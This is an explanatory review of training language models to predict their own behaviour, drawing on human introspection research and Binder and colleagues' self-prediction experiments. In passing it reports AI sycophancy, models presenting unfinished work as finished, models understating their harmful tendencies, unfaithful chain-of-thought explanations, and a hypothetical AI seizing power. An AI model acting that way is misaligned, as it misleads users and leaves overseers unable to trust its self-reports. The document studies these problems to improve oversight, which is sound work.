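# Training Language Models to Predict Their Own Behavior: Does It Produce Reliable Self-Knowledge?

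## Why anyone trains a model to predict itself

Self-prediction training teaches a language model to describe its own behavior. A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have been trained further to act as assistants. In self-prediction training, researchers first record how a model responds to many prompts. Then they ask it, in separate conversations, what it would do if it received those prompts, and adjust it until its answers match the record. Developers are interested in this method because they would like to learn about a model's tendencies by asking it, and an ordinary model's answers to such questions are weak evidence.

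### An honest answer that is wrong

Suppose a company trains an assistant using scores from human raters, who unintentionally give higher scores to replies that flatter them. Testers later show the assistant 200 essays, each twice, once labeled as the user's work and once as a stranger's. The assistant praises 70% of the essays labeled as the user's and 40% of those labeled as a stranger's. The testers then ask whether it favors answers that please its evaluators. It answers no, and the answer is sincere in the sense that nothing the model represents about itself contradicts it.

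The case is hypothetical, but the tendency is common and is called sycophancy. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues later studied the behavior in five assistants. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that human raters, and the models trained on their choices, frequently prefer a sycophantic response to a truthful correction. OpenAI recalled one model update because it was too sycophantic, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026).

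An interview can fail here even if the model never says anything it takes to be false. Raters' scores changed how the assistant responds to essays, but nobody scored it on describing that change, so it may not have formed any description of it. It still has to answer the question, and its answer may instead come from what people have written about themselves and about AI, or from ways of talking about itself that raters may have rewarded. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) gives both influences as reasons to regard the self-reports of ordinary language models as spurious. The assistant's denial might even be an example of the tendency it denies, since the person asking is an evaluator and "no" is the pleasing answer.

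Some evidence suggests that errors of this sort lean in a flattering direction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models understate harmful behavior when a question is about themselves, compared with the same question about a generic AI agent. That finding doesn't show whether the models are sincere. Sometimes a plain question is enough to get an accurate answer. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic's models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 stop work early and present it as finished. The post speculates that "subconscious" drives are the cause, but it also reports that the model, when asked whether it completed the instructions, typically answers straight away that it did not.

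The troubling possibility is *unwitting misalignment*: harmful aims or tendencies in a model that does not represent itself as having them. The post *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?* works with a narrower notion. It counts an AI as "unknowingly misaligned" if the AI is less confident than its human overseers about its own future egregious behavior and the goals behind it. One of its examples is an assistant that behaves well until it meets a blatant opportunity to seize power. If its training data contained no stories about AI takeovers, the idea may never have come up before, and the assistant could not have predicted what it would do. A lie detector has nothing to pick up in such a model, and a request to confess yields nothing. (A model that knows and keeps quiet poses a different problem, which calls for different remedies.)

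No one knows how often this happens, but the post's author guesses about 4.5% of misaligned AIs. The figure multiplies a 25% chance that the AI cannot learn its values by looking inward, a 30% chance that it cannot work them out from its past conduct or by thinking through future situations, and a 60% chance that humans can discover them by experiment while the AI cannot. The author calls these very quick guesses. The definition also excludes models whose aims are unknown to their developers as well, though accurate self-reports from those models would be the most useful. Harmful models are not always ignorant of what they are like. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that further training had made harmful rated themselves as more harmful. Developers still have reason to care about gaps in self-knowledge.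 *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it intends for its models, lists limited self-knowledge among the main sources of unsafe behavior and acknowledges that imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values.

### What the training consists of

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it computes with. *Fine-tuning* trains an already capable model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, called the *training label*, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable.

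Self-prediction training uses labels that come from measuring the model's behavior, whereas in most fine-tuning a person writes or approves the label. For example, researchers give the assistant an essay and observe that it praises the essay. This is its *object-level behavior*, what it does when it actually receives the prompt. They then build a training example that describes the same prompt, asks whether the assistant would praise the essay, and has the label "yes". The assistant's answer to such a question is a *self-prediction*, and the answer counted as correct in training or scoring is the *ground-truth label*.

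Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) instead. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) did this for one of its models. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a correction BA to it, where B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, training sets 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original count. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it is in place it acts on everything the model does, including the behavior the model is learning to describe.

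A good score on the training examples proves little, because the model may have memorized them. Researchers therefore use a *held-out test*, which scores the model on examples kept out of training. The test is harder when those examples differ more from the training examples. For a model trained on essays, new essays are an easy test, a new kind of task is harder, and a new kind of question about itself is the hardest of the three.

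This research often uses two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. It can mislead when one answer dominates. An assistant that praises 70% of essays reaches 70% accuracy by predicting praise every time. For predictions of rates, researchers often use *correlation* (r), which runs from −1 to +1. It is +1 when predicted and actual rates rise and fall together in a straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model predicts it will flatter users in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases in three settings, but actually does so in 50%, 60% and 70%, its correlation is +1 even though each prediction is 40 percentage points too low.

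### From questions with known answers to questions without

The testers in the essay case did not need the interview, because they had already counted. Self-reports would be useful where nobody has counted or knows what to count. The proposal is to train a model on varied questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, and hope that the accuracy carries over to questions whose answers they cannot check. If it did, developers could, as Binder and colleagues put it, "simply ask" a model about its beliefs and goals.

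Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models at Anthropic to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that the model's answer would be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To create the training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and graded the answers. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", which pushed the estimate toward two thirds. An extra component attached to the model produced the estimate as a number. The team also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but dropped this after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

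The largest model did well on held-out trivia, scoring 0.86. This score is the chance that a question the model usually got right received a higher P(IK) than one it usually got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. The same model, trained only on trivia, scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on filling in a missing word in a passage and 0.62 on math word problems. P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. It was 18% for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, and rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

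A model could get such scores with no knowledge of itself, because some questions are hard for everyone, and a model that has learned which ones will predict its own failures fairly well. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models, A and B, which had the same design but had learned from different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only B did. B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. The researchers also trained each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. For predicting B, starting from B worked slightly better than starting from A (0.87 against 0.85), but for predicting A it made no difference. Each model's estimates therefore reflected something particular to that model, though not much, and general difficulty probably accounts for most of the rest.

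A year later, Perez and Long broadened the idea into a research program, though they ran no experiments. They were interested in moral status, meaning whether an AI system could have experiences or desires that would make its treatment matter for its own sake. They proposed training a model on a wide range of questions about itself, such as which tools it can use, whether it wrote a given passage, how it would reply to a given question, and which part of the input most influenced its answer. Developers know the answers to some of these questions from the system's design, but labeling others requires progress in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

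Perez and Long argue that this training might generalize because it teaches a model to apply concepts to itself. The model learns concepts such as uncertainty and task performance from text, and the training teaches it to apply them to itself correctly. Researchers then test it on concepts they left out of the training, such as whether it internally represents some feature. If it applies those correctly too, they have some reason to hope that it will do the same with "desire" or "pain". Perez and Long's questions for this last stage include whether there are behaviors or inputs that the model tries to seek out or avoid, and why, which would be a suitable question for the flattering assistant.

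Perez and Long also saw that a model could pass by relying on outside knowledge. As a control, they suggested training a second copy on matched questions that don't refer to the model itself ("What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" in place of "What is your average accuracy...?") and checking whether the two copies answer the uncheckable questions differently. Even so, they were not confident that self-reports could become reliable enough to be informative. One of their worries was that the training might change the states it was meant to reveal.

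The weak point is the last step, from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. However many categories of question researchers withhold from training, they can only test the model on questions whose answers they can score. Success on those makes it more plausible that the model has a general ability to report on itself. But the uncheckable questions may still differ in whatever way made them uncheckable, for instance because they concern aims that show up only in rare situations. Later experiments have tried to reduce this uncertainty by examining what the training actually teaches.

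### Access, motives and labels

Suppose the essay assistant is trained to predict itself and then correctly predicts that it will praise a user's weak poem. It may have used access to its own states, or it may have relied on a regularity that anyone could learn, which is that assistants tend to praise what users write. If a different model with the same records predicts the praise just as well, the training has taught the assistant to predict AI assistants in general, including itself. This is the trivia problem of Kadavath and colleagues again, but it matters more here.

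A model could learn to predict its own behavior very well and still be unable to tell why it behaves that way. For example, *Sweet Talkers* cites a finding that a follow-up like "Are you sure?" can make models change their answer 46% of the time. A model could predict these reversals without knowing whether it is seeking the user's approval or treating the challenge as evidence of a mistake. Both explanations fit the ordinary case, but they predict different behavior when, for instance, the model learns that the user sends the same follow-up to every answer, right or wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that the word "sycophancy" implies an intention to win approval, while automated tests may be unable to identify which factors drive the behavior.

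*Does a trained report depend on the model's internals, or only on the labels it was taught?* Suppose the developers, having counted the flattery, train the assistant to say that it favors answers that please its evaluators, so its report is now correct. They then remove the flattery through other training that never mentions the subject, and ask again. If the report depended on the tendency, the answer should change to "no". If the assistant still says that it favors such answers, it was repeating what it was trained to say, and its earlier correct answer was no better as evidence than its original denial.

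## How people learn about their own reasons

People explain their own behavior fluently when asked, but psychologists have argued for decades about where these explanations come from. One possibility is *introspection*, in which a person looks inward and reports what is there. Another is that people infer their own reasons much as they infer anyone else's, from what they did and from general beliefs about why people do such things. These inferences are often right, but when they are wrong, the result is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

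### Attitudes inferred from conduct

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965 and developed it in papers in 1967 and 1972. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, its first postulate is that people learn about their attitudes, emotions and other internal states partly by inferring them from their own behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, that person has to rely on the same outward evidence as an outside observer. A man who has never thought about whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he must, since he is always eating it.

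Bem made his case by reinterpreting a famous experiment. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools and emptying it again. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had not spoken to the next participant gave an average rating of −0.45, those paid $20 gave −0.05, and those paid $1 gave +1.35.

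Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Twenty dollars was reason enough to lie but one dollar was not, so the students who got $1 relieved their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. Bem thought the result could be explained without this discomfort. An observer who hears a student praise the tasks for $20 will attribute the praise to the money, but if the student got $1, the observer will suppose that he means it. On Bem's account, the student reasons about himself in the same way. To show that this was enough, Bem described the experiment to outsiders and had them estimate the student's attitude. Their average was +0.52 for a student who got $1, −1.96 for one who got $20 and −1.56 for one who told no lie. These estimates are lower than the students' own ratings, but the estimate for the $1 student is again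 the highest.

The outsiders could predict which group would say it had enjoyed itself without access to the students' minds. This does not show that the students reached their answers the same way, since two methods can lead to the same result. Jones and Nisbett (1971) also found that people who perform an act name different causes for it than people who watch. Lipschitz (1974), in *The observing actor*, took this as proof that Bem's proposal was false. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focus on the actor explain the act by the actor's own motivation, while those who focus on the situation explain it by outside inducements.

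Supporters of dissonance theory and self-perception theory could usually explain results that the other side had predicted, so it was hard to devise a decisive experiment. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that self-perception explains attitude change after people endorse a position they find acceptable, even if it is not their favorite, and that dissonance explains it after they endorse a position they reject.

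Dissonance is supposed to be unpleasant, so in their test they gave some subjects an external stimulus to blame for any unease they felt. If unease drives the change in attitude, blaming it on something else should prevent the change. It did so among subjects who had endorsed a position they rejected, whose attitudes ended up no different from those of people who had been given little choice. Subjects who had endorsed an acceptable position changed their attitudes anyway. So people may infer a mild attitude from their conduct as an onlooker would, but when they act against a firm conviction, unease that the onlooker cannot feel affects what they come to believe.

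### Four identical pairs of stockings

Bem was mainly concerned with what people think they feel. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked whether people know what causes their judgments and choices. In their best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

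Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why it occurs. Shoppers may habitually look around before choosing, and so hold off on the items they see early.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of them chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. These cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these reports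 were unreliable too. For each target answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%.

People also report influences that do not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some copies left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but the average impact ratings with and without it differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

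Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering how the response came about. They base these judgments on rules and theories that they mostly get from their culture. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. His answer could well be true, since many such theories are true, but an acquaintance who wasn't at the party might have given the same one.

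The individual studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some studies, the cause people overlooked may have been less important than the one they named, although this is hard to argue for the stockings, which did not differ in knit or sheerness. Nisbett and Wilson also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They say they were bad at finding them, since their own guesses about which stimuli would matter were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

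### Comparing the actor with an observer

An accurate report could come from introspection or from a good theory, so accuracy alone doesn't show which. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows (1977) that could distinguish the two. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers independently varied whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

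Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. She then said how each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate the true average effect of a factor by comparing the ratings of readers who had encountered it with those of readers who had not. A second group, the observers, never saw a file. They answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

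| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence. Observers who had read nothing could also guess these influences, and their guesses correlated .98 with the true effects, because it is common knowledge that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports bore almost no relation to the true effects but still agreed closely with the observers' guesses. Both groups were probably drawing on the same beliefs about what makes people likable or flexible.

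Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter definition of awareness, under which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than an observer's who knows the stimulus and the response in general terms. By this standard, the readers' accurate reports about intelligence are not evidence that they had access to their own mental processes. Kadavath and colleagues applied the same logic when they trained two models on each other's records.

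In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The first objection has some merit, because Nisbett and Wilson treat wrong reports as evidence against access and attribute correct ones to theories that happened to fit. The observer comparison partly answers it, since reports more accurate than the observers' would count against Nisbett and Wilson's position. Smith and Miller also criticized the statistics, and when they reanalyzed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that readers had access to their mental processes.

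The published correlations are fragile. Each one compares five average reports with five average effects, one for each factor. If the factors are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of .11 from five points runs from about −.86 to +.90. Averaging also hides differences between people. Suppose one reader was unusually put off by the spilled coffee and knew it. Because she read only one version of the file, nobody could measure how much the coffee had affected her, and her report would simply be averaged with the others. The experiment therefore tests whether readers as a group know more than observers as a group, but not whether each reader knows something about herself. Later experiments that use many choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to different factors have produced more favorable evidence of self-knowledge.

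### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Choice blindness experiments let researchers catch people in a mistake. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and had them point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

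Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, or about a quarter when the researchers included cases in which people said afterward that they had suspected something. In the rest, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings, which could not have been why they picked the other one. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with explanations of genuine choices and found few differences.

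Poor memory for a stranger's face may explain some of the failure, and a participant who praises the earrings may be giving an honest reason for liking the face they now see. A quick choice with nothing at stake is also easy to forget. But if people were reporting a memory of how they chose, their explanations of genuine choices should have differed from their explanations of choices they hadn't made, and the two were mostly alike.

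In all these studies, people explain something they have already done. In self-prediction training, a model predicts what it would do, and people make characteristic errors at that task too. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students some weeks before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a flower and what share of their fellow students would. Of these students, 83% said they would buy one, and they expected 56% of the others to do so. In the end, 43% of students bought one. In another of their studies, students imagined that they had just received $5 for taking part in an experiment and could give some of it to charity. They predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83. People who actually faced the decision gave $1.53.

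The students predicted other students' behavior fairly well but were worse at predicting their own. Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference to *base rates*, meaning how often people in general do something. Students used base rates when predicting what others would do but tended to disregard them when predicting their own behavior. They presumably had private evidence about themselves, such as their good intentions, and it made their predictions worse. A model might have the same problem, since models also tend to describe themselves flatteringly. Its self-prediction can therefore draw on inside information and still be less accurate than an outsider's guess.

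### What people may still be able to report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's findings mostly reflected the kind of question people were asked. In Ericsson and Simon's account, short-term memory holds the information a person is currently attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle only has to put that information into words, which generally leaves the thinking undisturbed. Someone asked later has to retrieve the information, and some of it will have faded. If the question is about something the person never attended to, there is nothing to retrieve, and the person has to infer an answer. The shoppers presumably attended to how the stockings looked and felt, but they had no reason to attend to how the table's layout affected their judgment, so they could only guess when asked about causes.

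Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to tell a memory from a guess. If an experimenter asks people whether they broke a problem into smaller goals, a simple "yes" proves little, because they could say it without remembering anything. Their answer is more convincing if they immediately describe particular goals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence of how they solved it. General questions get less reliable answers than specific ones. A person who has worked through dozens of problems and is then asked "How did you do these tasks?" must put together a summary from whatever comes to mind. But developers most want to ask general questions, such as whether, across hundreds of conversations, the essay assistant favors answers that please its evaluators.

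*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a recent defense of introspection, reconsiders the stockings example and argues that skeptics have misunderstood what introspection is for. On this view, people introspect on the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. The paper also argues that skeptics have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a past event. This may well be right about what the word means, but it defends introspection by excluding the causes of a decision, which are what a developer asking about flattery wants to know. An accurate description of how the assistant weighed an essay's merits would not help the developer if it left out the label that swayed the assistant's judgment.

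In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson by arguing that people have no direct access even to their current judgments, intentions and decisions. According to his interpretive theory, people work out their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. This faculty evolved for dealing with others and receives only sensory information, which in a person's own case includes mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds. People therefore know more about themselves than others do because they have more evidence, but they still have to interpret it. If he is right, people should confabulate when the evidence is misleading, and confabulating should feel just like getting the answer right.

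Other philosophers think that people use two methods. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that a separate mechanism detects a person's own current beliefs and desires, but that people use theory to reason about why they acted. The stocking study is compatible with this view because the shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair, not about which pair they preferred. Carruthers answers that a two-method view must specify in advance when each method operates. Otherwise its defenders can attribute every error to interpretation and every success to direct access. Smith and Miller made a similar objection to Nisbett and Wilson, who argued against direct access.

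### From people to models

Language models confabulate too, and some examples closely resemble the human ones. Many models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these steps often leave out what determined the answer. In a 2023 experiment, for example, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that place on a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

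Barez and colleagues also review work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of its computation resembled looking up the rough total of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is how schoolchildren learn to add and how anyone might plausibly do the sum. A model that had learned about arithmetic only from human writing could give this explanation with no information about its own processing, just as the observers in the applicant study could answer without a file.

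Later models with longer reasoning were only slightly more forthcoming about what influenced their answers. When Chen and colleagues put a hint in the prompt that gave away an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models adjust the settings of a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The changes often worked even though the models' explanations of why were wrong. This study tested models' understanding of compilers rather than of themselves, but it is another reason not to assume that a model knows a cause because it explains it confidently.

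The wording of a question can also affect a model's reports about itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting. They then reworded the prompt to state that Gemini was a language model and therefore had a temperature. Gemini now answered that its temperature was "relatively low" when it was set low, citing the consistency of its recent responses, but still denied having one when it was set high.

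When a model correctly infers one of its settings from text it wrote, Comșa and Shanahan count the answer as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting affects the text and the text affects the answer. This is also very close to Bem's account, in which people learn about themselves from their own conduct. It would not count as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because anyone who read the same text could draw the same conclusion. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini how it had written a poem about elephants, and it replied that it had read the poem aloud several times. They attribute this reply to imitation of human writers.

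The observer comparison also applies to models, and it works better for them than for people. Nisbett and Bellows could not have the same woman form a first impression of the applicant both with and without the coffee. Researchers can give a model the same file a thousand times, with one detail changed and no memory of earlier runs, to measure how much that detail affects this particular model. They can then check whether the model's report fits its own case better than an observer's guess does. The human studies also suggest testing influences that nobody would expect, because a model that correctly reports one is less likely to be repeating common knowledge than a model that correctly reports an obvious influence.

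These human failures may not carry over to language models. Ericsson and Simon's explanation depends on attention and short-term memory, and nobody has established that a language model has a comparable boundary between what it can and can't report. More importantly, the people in these experiments had no training in the task. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate, and mention that they had not tried coaching people in introspection. Even a coached person would get only occasional feedback, because few motives can be checked against a known answer. A model, unlike a person, can be trained on thousands of scored self-predictions, with each error directly adjusting its weights. The human record is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a trained model might become, though greater accuracy would not by itself be evidence of introspective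 access.

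## Self-prediction: the training method and its first results

In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behavior, using about 30,000 scored questions for each, and compared every trained model with another model trained on the same answers. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do, but researchers still use the method. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training in four model families in 2026 and found that it improved models' predictions about single prompts but not their knowledge of their general tendencies.

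### Building a training example

Suppose a prompt asks which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Togo". The researchers collect this answer at temperature 0, the setting at which a model gives its most probable response, and extract a property of it, such as its second character, "o". In a new conversation that doesn't include the answer, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked the question about countries, and they train it to reply "o".

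Binder and colleagues used several properties of this sort. Some concerned the form of the response, such as its first, second or third character or word, whether it started with a vowel, or whether a number was even. Others concerned a choice the model made. In one prompt, a company could raise its prices significantly, and the model had to pick between "Let's do it!" and "That's unfair to our customers." The matching self-prediction question was whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. Of the properties used in training, this one was closest to what a developer would want to ask about.

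The questions are about properties of a response, such as its second character, because a model could answer "What would you say?" without predicting anything. It could ignore the words "suppose you were asked", respond to the rest of the prompt as usual, and be right. To give the second character, it has to work out something about a response it hasn't written.

For a similar reason, the researchers did not let the models reason aloud. Suppose a model has to predict the second letter of its answer to a prompt that asks which animal comes after fish, dog and panda. If it could write out its reasoning, it would write "Lion" and then read off the "i". If it can't, it has to settle on an animal and find the second letter within a single *forward pass*, the run through the network that produces the next piece of text. Binder and colleagues considered this a stricter test and left reasoning aloud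 for later work.

The models were trained on six sets of prompts and tested on six others. In the training sets, they completed sentences from Wikipedia, continued lists of countries and of colors, made choices about wealth and about power, and answered science questions. In the held-out sets, they completed sentences from stories, continued lists of animals and of English words, made choices about short-term rewards and about self-preservation, and answered questions on academic subjects. The models predicted the same properties of their answers in training and testing. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of the country it would name was tested on predicting the second character of an animal. The main results therefore show whether self-prediction carries over to new kinds of tasks, but not whether it extends to new kinds of questions about the model's own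 behavior.

### How much the training helped

On the held-out sets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who ignored the prompt and always gave the model's most common answer to that type of question. These averages combine easy and hard questions, so the scores for separate properties are more informative:

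| Property predicted | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Matches a described choice (such as wealth-seeking) | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
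| Falls in a given set of options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Random guessing would get half of the even-or-odd questions right, so 60.7% is a modest score. The 49.8% for the second character is much more impressive because there are many possible answers. Predictions of the third word hardly improved, and GPT-4o still did no better on them than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

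The scores before training probably make the gains look larger than they are. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong prediction. Trained models nearly always answered. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer such questions at all, which has little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models also don't always give the same response to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, which limits how high the scores could go.

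### Comparison with an outsider

The comparison between models avoids the problem of refusals, because both models have been trained to answer. Binder and colleagues count a model's correct report of a fact about itself as introspection if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. This is close to the standard that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. In practice nobody could hand over all of a model's training data, so the researchers gave the second model the same examples of behavior that the first had trained on, and assumed that these would work about as well.

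The researchers first trained Llama 70B to predict its own behavior. This training changed its behavior slightly, so they recorded the trained version's responses and used them to train GPT-4o to predict it. Training one model to predict another is called *cross-prediction*. These records should have given GPT-4o a small advantage, since they came from the exact model it would be tested on. Both models then answered questions about how the trained Llama would respond to the held-out prompts.

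Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted it with only 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. One model being a better predictor overall would not explain both results. GPT-4 also predicted itself more accurately than other models predicted it. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points on the held-out sets and none on new prompts from the training sets.

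The researchers tested whether GPT-4o needed more examples by training it on increasing numbers of Llama's records, but more records of the same kind did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 34.7% with 5,000, then leveled off, at 35.2% with 10,000, 34.5% with 20,000 and 35.1% with 30,000. The last figure is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, which used the same two models, so Llama's real advantage may be closer to 13 points than to 17.

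The training questions might also have confused the outsider, because they addressed it as "you" even though the answers described a different model. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-4o on questions that referred to "another model". It predicted GPT-4 with 35.7% accuracy, up from 34.9% with the original wording but still far below GPT-4's 48.6% on itself. They also considered whether the models might be following simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, but a capable outsider with thousands of examples should have been able to learn rules like that too.

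These self-predictions are hard to explain by general knowledge about AI models alone. Whether the results establish privileged access, a way of learning about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks, depends on how one defines access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling each other, but finds no proof that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

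### Predicting how often

The training labels recorded only a model's most probable response, yet the trained models also learned something about how likely their other responses were. Suppose a model, asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" in "cat" and "bat" and "e" in "bear". If asked to predict the second letter of its answer, the model should therefore say "a" 60 + 10 = 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A model is *well calibrated* if its predictions match its actual frequencies.

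The training data did not include these frequencies. At temperature 0, the model in the example always outputs "cat", so its label is always "a". A model that had learned only to reproduce the labels would output "a" every time.

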